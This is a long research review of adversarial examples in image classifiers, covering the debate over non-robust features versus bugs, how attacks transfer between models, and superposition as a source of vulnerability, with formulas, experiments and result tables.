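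The reason for the gap matters more for interpretation than its size. Li and colleagues infer that the vulnerability does not lie in the data alone and that the training method has to change as well. To see what the network trained on the robust dataset had learned, Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction with that network's activations. The resulting pictures resembled those of the non-robust dataset, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a picture that contains robust features also contains non-robust ones. In that case, a dataset cannot determine which features a network will use, because features also depend on how the network processes its input. If they are right, no one can sort the contents of a picture into robust and non-robust features without specifying the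 model.

### What the non-robust features look like

None of these experiments displays a non-robust feature in a form that a person could inspect. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in the simplest place, among linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixels. Write the weights as $a$ and let $\|a\|_\Sigma$ be the standard deviation of $a^T x$ over natural images with mean zero. The feature, scaled to variance one, is $f(x) = a^T x / \|a\|_\Sigma$. Because $f$ is linear, the worst perturbation lowers the score by the same amount for every image, and

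$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness, and the second is its fragility. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of $a$. A feature is fragile if natural images vary little along it, because a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ is then large compared with that variation.

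Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the directions along which the images vary, ordered from most variation to least. The directions with the least variation are patterns of fine detail, and they were both fragile and nearly useless. No single direction was both useful and fragile, but Goh could make such a feature by adding up all the fragile directions, each with the sign that agreed with the label. This is the same mechanism as in the artificial task with 10,000 weak signals, but with real photographs. If deep networks use features of this kind, they may rely on many faint patterns that predict the label together, with no distinctive pattern to find.

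He could also use the loophole to make one, by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. The fixed-target experiment distinguishes the two constructions, but he considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

Models that learn from fine detail alone also provide evidence that it can be useful. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed to classifiers trained only on the high-frequency component of images, the rapid changes from pixel to pixel that remain after a filter removes broad shapes and areas of color. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as a complement to their own, since the classifiers learn to label these images correctly even though the images mean little to people. The finding avoids several of the objections to retraining, because no attack produced the patterns and no earlier model could have influenced them. It shows that a frequency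 range contains useful information, but adversarial perturbations need not use that information.

For deep networks, the closest thing to a picture of the features is an image made by changing random noise until the network's activations match those for a real photograph. Li and colleagues show such images for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The images made with a robust model have recognizable edges and colors, while those made with a standard model still look like noise. Even so, a new network trained on the noise-like images can label real photographs.

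## Comparing models: which adversarial examples transfer

Researchers can also look for regularities without retraining, by testing one model's adversarial examples on other models. Suppose a perturbation makes a classifier call a bird a cat because it contains a faint pattern found in real photographs of cats. Other networks trained on similar photographs may have learned the same pattern, so many of them should also misclassify the bird as a cat. If the perturbation instead exploits an accident of one network's random starting weights, it should not fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because two models trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

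The reasoning can fail in two ways. Models may share a flaw that doesn't correspond to any pattern in the data, or two models may learn different real patterns, in which case an attack on one will not transfer to the other.

### Learning from perturbations and being fooled by them

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of their account. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, which was made by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used deep network. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set, judged by their accuracy on clean images, were fooled more often.

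We would expect this if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's features. But the sample is only five architectures, and the pattern could also arise because architectures that resemble ResNet-50 recover more of its behavior from the perturbations and share more of its quirks.

Some researchers treat transfer as a measure of shared features. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compares ordinary perturbations, each made for one image, with universal ones, each of which changes a network's answer on many images. The universal ones transferred much less well, both to a network of the same architecture with different starting weights and to a network of another architecture. The paper infers that models share fewer of the features that universal perturbations use. This assumes that perturbations transfer because models share features,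 but universal perturbations would also transfer less well if they relied more on quirks of individual models.

### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can avoid transfer almost entirely. He starts from the observation that PGD tends to pick up real features along the way. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture bluer. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks of the same architecture from different starting weights and used them as a check on the attack. If $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the true label and $y_{targ}$ is the target, each step is

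$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f, x_t, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i, x_t, y)]\big)\Big).$$

These steps minimize what he calls a disentangled loss,

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i[L(f_i, x, y)].$$

The left term is low when the attacked network classifies the picture as a plane, and the right term is low when the other ten still classify it as a dog. Making the picture bluer would lower the left term but raise the right one, so the search favors changes that affect only the attacked network.

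Nakkiran tested the results on a network that was not among the ten. He also built fixed-target sets from both kinds of attack and retrained on them. The table gives his results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Attacked network gives the target label | New network gives the target label | Accuracy on clean images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
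| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The attack almost always succeeds within the same budget as PGD, so a network has many weaknesses that similarly trained networks lack. A new network trained on the $\ell_\infty$ version learned the wrong labels instead, matching the shifted label on 75.9% of test images.

The drop to 2.5% does not by itself show that the perturbations lack cat patterns. The right-hand term of the loss rewards any change that raises the ten other networks' confidence in the true class. A perturbed bird image labeled "cat" may therefore contain extra bird patterns, which would push accuracy below chance even if some cat patterns remained. Random targets avoid this problem, because bird patterns then predict no particular label. With random targets, Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% accuracy on clean images, compared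 with 10% for guessing and 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. These perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing another network can learn from.

In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and his co-authors accept that such examples are bugs but argue that the result supports their view, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

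Both sides are right about what they claim, but they still disagree about what proportion of adversarial examples are bugs. Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get adversarial examples that were purely bugs, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find something else. But his experiment does not measure how many bugs an ordinary attack finds.

### Sorting adversarial examples with an ensemble

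Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. They then asked how much an attack on the first network changed the average answer of the others:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged output, $x_{src}$ is the original image and $x_{adv}$ is the altered one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for two natural images with the labels in question. If an attack changes an image's label from bird to cat, a value near 1 means that the other networks' outputs for the original and altered images differ as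 much as their outputs for a real bird and a real cat. A value near 0 means that the outputs are almost the same, and Crawford and her co-authors call such an example an adversarial bug.

They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD at several budgets and kept only the attacks that succeeded. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. One column covers a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly.

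| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary network | Trained with SAM | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly produce bugs, and stronger ones mostly change features that other networks also use. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug takes a smaller perturbation than manipulating a feature, and that gradient-based attacks tend to manipulate features once the perturbation budget is large enough. For the ordinary network, the switch to features is complete at 8/255, a common budget in this field and the one Nakkiran used for his $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

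Weak attacks might also score low for a less interesting reason. A slight change to a real feature can change a network's answer if the network was already close to switching, while barely affecting the outputs of four other networks on average. Such an example would count as a bug even though it works through a feature. Crawford and her co-authors accept that bugs and feature-using examples probably lie on a continuum.

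The SAM results are the best evidence that the two kinds also differ in mechanism. SAM more than halved the share of bugs at the smallest budget, but it did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to do so was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. If bugs were only milder changes to the same features, it would be odd for a training method to reduce one and not affect the other. Plots of the loss around individual examples support this. Bugs sit in narrow dips, while the loss around feature-using examples looks much like the loss around natural images.

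The researchers also tested whether adversarial examples still work after small changes to the image. They trained their network with random flips, crops, slight rotations and color shifts, which encourages it to use features that these changes don't affect. They applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the true class.

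This supports the idea that ordinary attacks work through learned features, but it compares two extremes. At 16/255, an ordinary attack should produce hardly any bugs. Nakkiran's method also strengthens the evidence for the true class, which may help the network return to it. The bugs that PGD produces on its own at small budgets might behave differently.

This approach assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a case where two models, one linear and one quadratic, do not. Both were trained on two of the MNIST digits and were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then added an artifact to the images based on "exclusive or", a rule that a quadratic model can compute and a linear one cannot. Both models were still easy to fool, but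 with different perturbations, and fooling both at once took a combination of the two. So an attack can exploit something that predicts the label and still fail to transfer. Crawford and her co-authors reduce this risk by using copies of a single architecture, though they expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets.

### Networks trained without labels

All these comparisons involve networks that learned from labeled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of one picture; masked image modeling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise.

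They trained each kind of network on the robust and non-robust datasets, then trained a simple linear classifier on its activations. To compare methods fairly, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with an ordinary supervised network and 0.141 with the diffusion model.

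Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not real features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training data so that a network gives a chosen answer when the pattern appears. They think a truly useful feature should help any learner, as the features people use seem to do.

That is a stricter standard than predicting the label, and their experiments do not show that non-robust features fail to predict the label. Training a network without labels does not reward it for using a faint pattern that predicts "cat", however well the pattern does so. The visible content of each image in the non-robust dataset also has no connection with the label.

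The features were also of some use to these networks. Contrastive learning had a ratio of 0.433 on CIFAR-10. In another of their tests, the contrastive model classified 78.5% of ordinary images correctly, and 0.433 of that is about 34%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and found the same pattern. With features from a contrastive model, a contrastive learner reached 60.0% and a supervised one 18.7%. With features from a diffusion model, a diffusion learner reached 31.1% and a supervised one 14.1%. Each method does best with its own kind of non-robust feature, so these features are better described as specific to a task than as unreal, and a perturbation made by attacking a classifier is a poor guide to what other learners would find in the same photographs.

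Attacks showed a similar pattern in tests by Li and colleagues. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Part of the gap comes from the attack's objective. When they attacked a contrastive network using its full training objective, its classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they pushed the activations for the altured image as far as possible from those for the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at classification reduced it to below 1%. They acknowledge that the divide between training methods is not absolute.

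### Fragile parts of recognizable patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat. The alternative is that they respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to dogs or cats.

To decide between these, they trained networks on the random-target and fixed-target sets, so that only non-robust features helped. They tested these networks on images rebuilt from the activations of a robust model, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the networks had learned separate artifacts, the rebuilt images would contain nothing they could use, and their accuracy would be no better than chance.

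| Training set | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10%) | Nine ImageNet classes (guessing: 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random-target | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Fixed-target | 11–14% | 22–24% |

The ranges cover rebuilt images from models of differing robustness. The fixed-target figures are the safer evidence, because leaked visible features cannot explain them. On CIFAR-10 these figures are barely above chance, so the case for entanglement depends mainly on the ImageNet results. Entanglement also fits the argument by Crawford and colleagues that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones. If so, a perturbation that looks like noise may strengthen fragments of a cat that a person would not recognize outside their usual arrangement.

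Springer and colleagues also found that slightly robust networks share more of their features with other networks. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, and 79.9% of those rebuilt from the features of a network trained to resist very small perturbations ($\epsilon = 1/16$ in the $\ell_2$ norm). As the researchers expected from this, attacks made on slightly robust networks also transferred better. Untargeted attacks improved only a little. Targeted attacks made on an ordinary network mostly failed to transfer to other architectures, but those made on a slightly robust network succeeded far more often.

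This complicates the use of transfer as a sign of hidden features, because the attacks that transfer best seem to alter features people can partly recognize. The results also contrast with Nakkiran's experiments, where 82.5% of ordinary $\ell_2$ attacks produced the target label in a new network. His networks all had the same architecture, unlike the targets in this study. The budgets and training also differed, but much of the transfer he measured seems to have depended on the shared architecture as well as on the data.

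### What models share when an attack transfers

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these influences more carefully. They trained 60 detectors to judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of earlier training (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They then attacked every detector and tested the resulting adversarial examples on all the others. They compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, while holding the other relevant characteristics fixed.

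They used two attacks with a budget of 8/255. One was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, optimizes a perturbation to keep working under small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
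| Earlier training | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Set of manipulated images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Under AutoAttack, sharing an architecture increased transfer about seven times as much as sharing the manipulated images did, which suggests that transfer doesn't only reflect regularities in the data. The order changes under CW-EOT, which fits the augmentation test by Crawford and colleagues. Perturbations that survive small changes to the picture seem to depend more on what the models learned from data. However, the two attacks also differ in other ways, and Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

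Failure to transfer between a single pair of models is also hard to interpret, because an example that fails on one model may still fool several others. On average, an attack on one detector fooled another only 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. But for 64.48% of images, on average, at least one of the available attacks worked, even when the researchers excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or all of its manipulated training images.

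Models can also share a weakness because they were trained the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers become sensitive in similar regions of the input, even when their architectures differ. Plain PGD transfers among them about as well as an attack designed for transfer, while transfer between robust and ordinary classifiers stays weak. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), by contrast, reports that attacks on adversarially trained models transfer well to a wide range of targets. The degree of robustness might explain the difference, since Springer and his co-authors found that untargeted transfer improved when the source model was slightly robust, then declined as the source became more robust.

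*Defense That Attacks* attributes the shared weakness to the models' focus on meaningful parts of objects, citing maps that estimate which pixels influenced each answer. If so, even a shared vulnerability comes from real features. But transfer alone can't confirm this, because adversarial examples would also transfer if adversarial training had merely left all these models with the same blind spot.

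Even when two models respond to the same real pattern, they may use it differently. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cases where the second model makes the same mistake as the first from cases where it makes a different one, and argues that different mistakes occur when the two models use the same non-robust features differently. A pattern that leads one network to classify an image as a cat may lead another to classify it as a dog, so the attacker's target label is not enough to establish what the pattern represents.

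Transfer also doesn't reveal how a model encodes a feature. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare two networks. The first computes activations $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels out, so the networks give the same output for every input, and every adversarial image for one is adversarial for the other. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large an effect on the second, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions, and is equally likely to push the output in either direction.

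Gupta and colleagues found much the same in practice with ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Image perturbations made to attack one network transferred to the others. Activation perturbations worked just as well on the attacked network but rarely transferred, with some exceptions at the first layer. The same adversarial images can therefore work on two models that encode the relevant features along different directions.

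Shared training data should support the argument from transfer better than other kinds of overlap, but it is ambiguous too. Detectors trained on the same manipulated faces may have learned a general property of such manipulations, or the same coincidence in that collection. Shared data did affect transfer in the early MNIST experiments by Szegedy and his co-authors, where attacks with the smaller perturbations transferred far better to a network trained on the same half of the data than to one trained on the other half.

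## Constructed tasks in which the true features are known

The features in a photograph aren't known in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a perturbation toward "cat" contains real features of cats. Some researchers avoid this problem by constructing data in which they choose the quantities that determine the label. They can then compare those quantities with the ones an attack changes. In the task with 10,000 weak signals, which was constructed this way, the attack reversed quantities that do predict the label. Other constructed tasks show that an attack can also succeed when the data contain no such quantities, or by changing real features that normally have little influence on the model's decision.

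### A fragile model without fragile features

Nakkiran constructed a task of telling all-black images (every pixel −1) from all-white ones (every pixel +1), each the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. The sum of the pixels still distinguishes black from white after an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.9, so the task has no useful feature that a small perturbation could reverse.

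He then trained a ResNet18, a fairly small deep network, on 10,000 of these images until it gave the assigned label for 99.9% of them, including the mislabeled ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The wrong labels explain the difference. About 1,000 images are mislabeled, and only the pixel noise distinguishes a mislabeled white image from the other white images. To fit all the labels, the network must give opposite answers to nearly identical images, so its output has to change steeply over short distances, which an attacker can exploit. Nakkiran reports that the effect needs both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

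This network is sensitive to faint patterns that predict nothing about new images, so studying the perturbations would only reveal quirks of the training set. Ilyas and his co-authors welcomed the task as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. Cleaner labels or shorter training would fix this kind of fragility, but not fragility that comes from how a network stores real features.

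### Superposition and interference

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They treated each number as one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the layer stores depends on their sparsity, meaning how often each one is zero. If all five are usually nonzero, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If each is zero 90% of the time, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

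The pentagon is a case of superposition. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so five directions must overlap, and the overlap causes interference. Suppose that feature $i$ has the value $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Projecting the activations onto the direction of feature $j$ then gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

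The first term is the value the network needs. The sum is interference from every other active feature, in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$.

In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions have an overlap of 0.31 and non-neighboring directions have an overlap of −0.81. If only feature 0 is active, with a value of 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each readout. This sets the two readouts of −0.81 to zero. Subtracting 0.31 from each readout before the ReLU also sets the two readouts of 0.31 to zero, but it reduces feature 0's readout from 1 to 0.69.

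This filtering works as long as few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose the signs so that all the interference pushes one readout in the same direction. Each contribution may be too small to matter, but together they can exceed what the network subtracts. A layer with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap is smaller but there are many more to add up.

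Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the increase closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. PGD-style searches did poorly because the ReLUs were usually at zero and gave no gradient, so the researchers derived the attacks from the weights. They note that more data may not remove the vulnerability, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Nakkiran's network, by contrast, was fragile because it had memorized errors.

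"Toy Models of Superposition" is cautious about how much of real models' vulnerability to adversarial inputs comes from superposition. It notes that superposition would explain several known facts, including why robust models are less accurate (they would have to give up features) and why they produce clearer visualizations.

### The best attack on overlapping directions

Elhage's networks reconstruct their input, whereas adversarial examples usually concern classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what superposition implies for a simple linear classifier. An encoder matrix $W_e$ turns the input $x$ into activations $h = W_e x$, and the score for class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads that class. An attacker who wants to move the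 answer from class $j$ to class $k$ has to raise $z_k - z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

That is the dot product of $\delta$ with a fixed vector. For a given $\ell_2$ budget, it is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector, so the best attack is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The transpose of the encoder maps the difference between the two classes' readout directions, $w_k - w_j$, back to the input. If $v_i$ is the encoder's direction for input $i$, the attack changes that input in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. It therefore changes any input whose direction is not orthogonal to the difference, including inputs unrelated to either class.

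In a small example, each of five classes has one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network represents the classes in two dimensions, along five directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon, and it uses the same direction to write and read each class. An attack from class 0 to class 1 then changes the five inputs in proportion to −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 2 and 4, which are neither the source nor the target.

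For an input with evidence 1 for class 0 and none for the others, multiplying the attack by 0.2 makes the scores of classes 0 and 1 equal, and any larger multiplier flips the answer. The table shows the result at 0.21.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.81 | −0.22 |
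| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.31 | −0.28 |

Class 0 still has by far the most evidence, so the correct answer has not changed, but the network now answers class 1.

A perturbation of length 0.37 is enough to reach the tipping point. A network with five dimensions could give each class its own direction at right angles to the others, and each score would then equal the evidence for its class. The best attack on that network lowers the evidence for class 0 by 0.5 and raises the evidence for class 1 by 0.5, which takes a perturbation of length 0.71. At that point the evidence for the two classes is tied, so going further changes the correct answer along with the network's and causes no error.

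The example omits the limits on inputs in the task that Stevinson and colleagues used. Those inputs lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker could not push the evidence for class 4 below zero. The best attack within these limits leaves class 4 alone, raises classes 1 and 2, and lowers class 0. Its length is about 0.47, and it still leaves class 0 with more than twice as much evidence as any other class.

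The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks with three classes in a plane, where the directions for classes 1 and 2 are at right angles. In one, the direction for class 3 lies halfway between them, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. In the other, the direction for class 3 is rotated 90 degrees from that position, and the same attack changes the evidence for class 3 most. The same evidence can therefore be harmless in one network and exploitable in another, which fits Crawford and colleagues' argument that robustness depends on the model.

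### Tests with a computable true label

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, in which several inputs can supply evidence for one class and most inputs are zero. The networks chose the correct class over 95% of the time. Because the correct class is always the one with the largest total, the researchers could recompute it after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct class. Experiments on photographs have to assume that the attack leaves the correct class unchanged.

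The researchers first compared the perturbations found by PGD with those given by the formula, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the network's outputs did not change the last two averages.

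This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is a mixture of readout directions carried back through the encoder, so the attack could hardly point anywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it also holds for networks without superposition, where the attack it describes changes only the evidence for the source and target classes. Attacks that do not compute the gradient directly are a somewhat better test. In the network with 90 classes, a method that estimates the gradient by trying small changes reached a similarity of 0.79, and one that uses only the scores reached 0.55.

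In one control, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned directions at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In another, the researchers forced the direction of one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

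The researchers also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Superposition probably explains much of this fall, but adding classes also tends to narrow the gap between the leading class and the runner-up, which would make any classifier easier to fool. Widening the layer while keeping the task fixed has a different drawback, because the network gains capacity as it loses superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, no control can put all the features at right angles to one another when a network of fixed width has more features than dimensions.

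Stevinson and colleagues also studied whether attacks transfer between networks. If the directions depend on random starting weights, two networks trained on the same task may arrange them differently, and an attack designed for one network may fail on the other. The experiment varied how closely the data constrain the arrangement. Inputs were independent in one version and came in pairs that were active together in another. In a third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbors on the ring were often active together. The networks tended to place features that occur together so that they interfere less, so correlated inputs allow fewer arrangements.

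| Inputs | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

What matters is the angles between the directions, because rotating a network's whole arrangement does not change the best attack on the input.

These results complicate the use of transfer as a sign of real patterns. All the networks trained on independent inputs use the same true features, yet only 5% of attacks transferred between them. An attack that fails to transfer may therefore work through real features that another network has arranged differently. With the ring, almost every attack transferred, even though none supplied enough evidence to change the correct answer. The networks shared an arrangement of features that reflects which inputs tend to occur together in the data, whereas an interpreter would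 be looking for what distinguishes the target class.

### Image classifiers with narrow layers

The true features of an image classifier are unknown, but the weights of its last layer offer a partial substitute. They give each class a known direction, so researchers can measure the overlaps between classes directly. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer (a bottleneck) just before the last one. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bottleneck had between 2 and 10 dimensions.

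They then tested whether overlaps in the last layer predict how an attack affects classes other than the source and the target. An attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car", for example, might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". For each successful attack, they used the gradients to estimate how far the perturbation shifted each class's score, and correlated this with the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the target and source directions. The table shows the correlations for CIFAR-10 alongside accuracy, for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

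| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On three other image datasets, the correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened, though less steeply when there were more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 dimensions. Low accuracy does not explain the pattern, since a ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional bottleneck had a correlation of 0.80 and classified 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

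A bottleneck is not necessary. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to confine a network's activations to fewer dimensions. When the researchers increased weight decay in transformers without a bottleneck, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Some of this trend would probably appear for any attack, because a two-dimensional layer offers few ways to move, and almost any change that favors the car over the truck will shift the other classes in a similar pattern. The last column of the table is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but the attack still removed about 85% of the correct answers, compared with about 80% at two dimensions. Overlap in the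 last layer therefore predicts the form of the attacks much better than it predicts how many succeed.

Stevinson and his co-authors read the same figures differently. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, in line with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack did not, which they take as a sign that the vulnerability is more than a general lack of capacity. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the network with ten dimensions is so fragile. Superposition in earlier layers is one candidate, but testing it would require first finding the features in those layers.

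Their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they say explicitly that it is not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so interference may be the main target when a network has little capacity and matter less otherwise.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder proposal that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If so, changing the amount of superposition should change robustness, and vice versa.

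They tested both directions of the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. With the attacks Elhage's team had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

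The number of features did not fully explain vulnerability, though. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where features settle into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others, which is consistent with the formula for the best attack.

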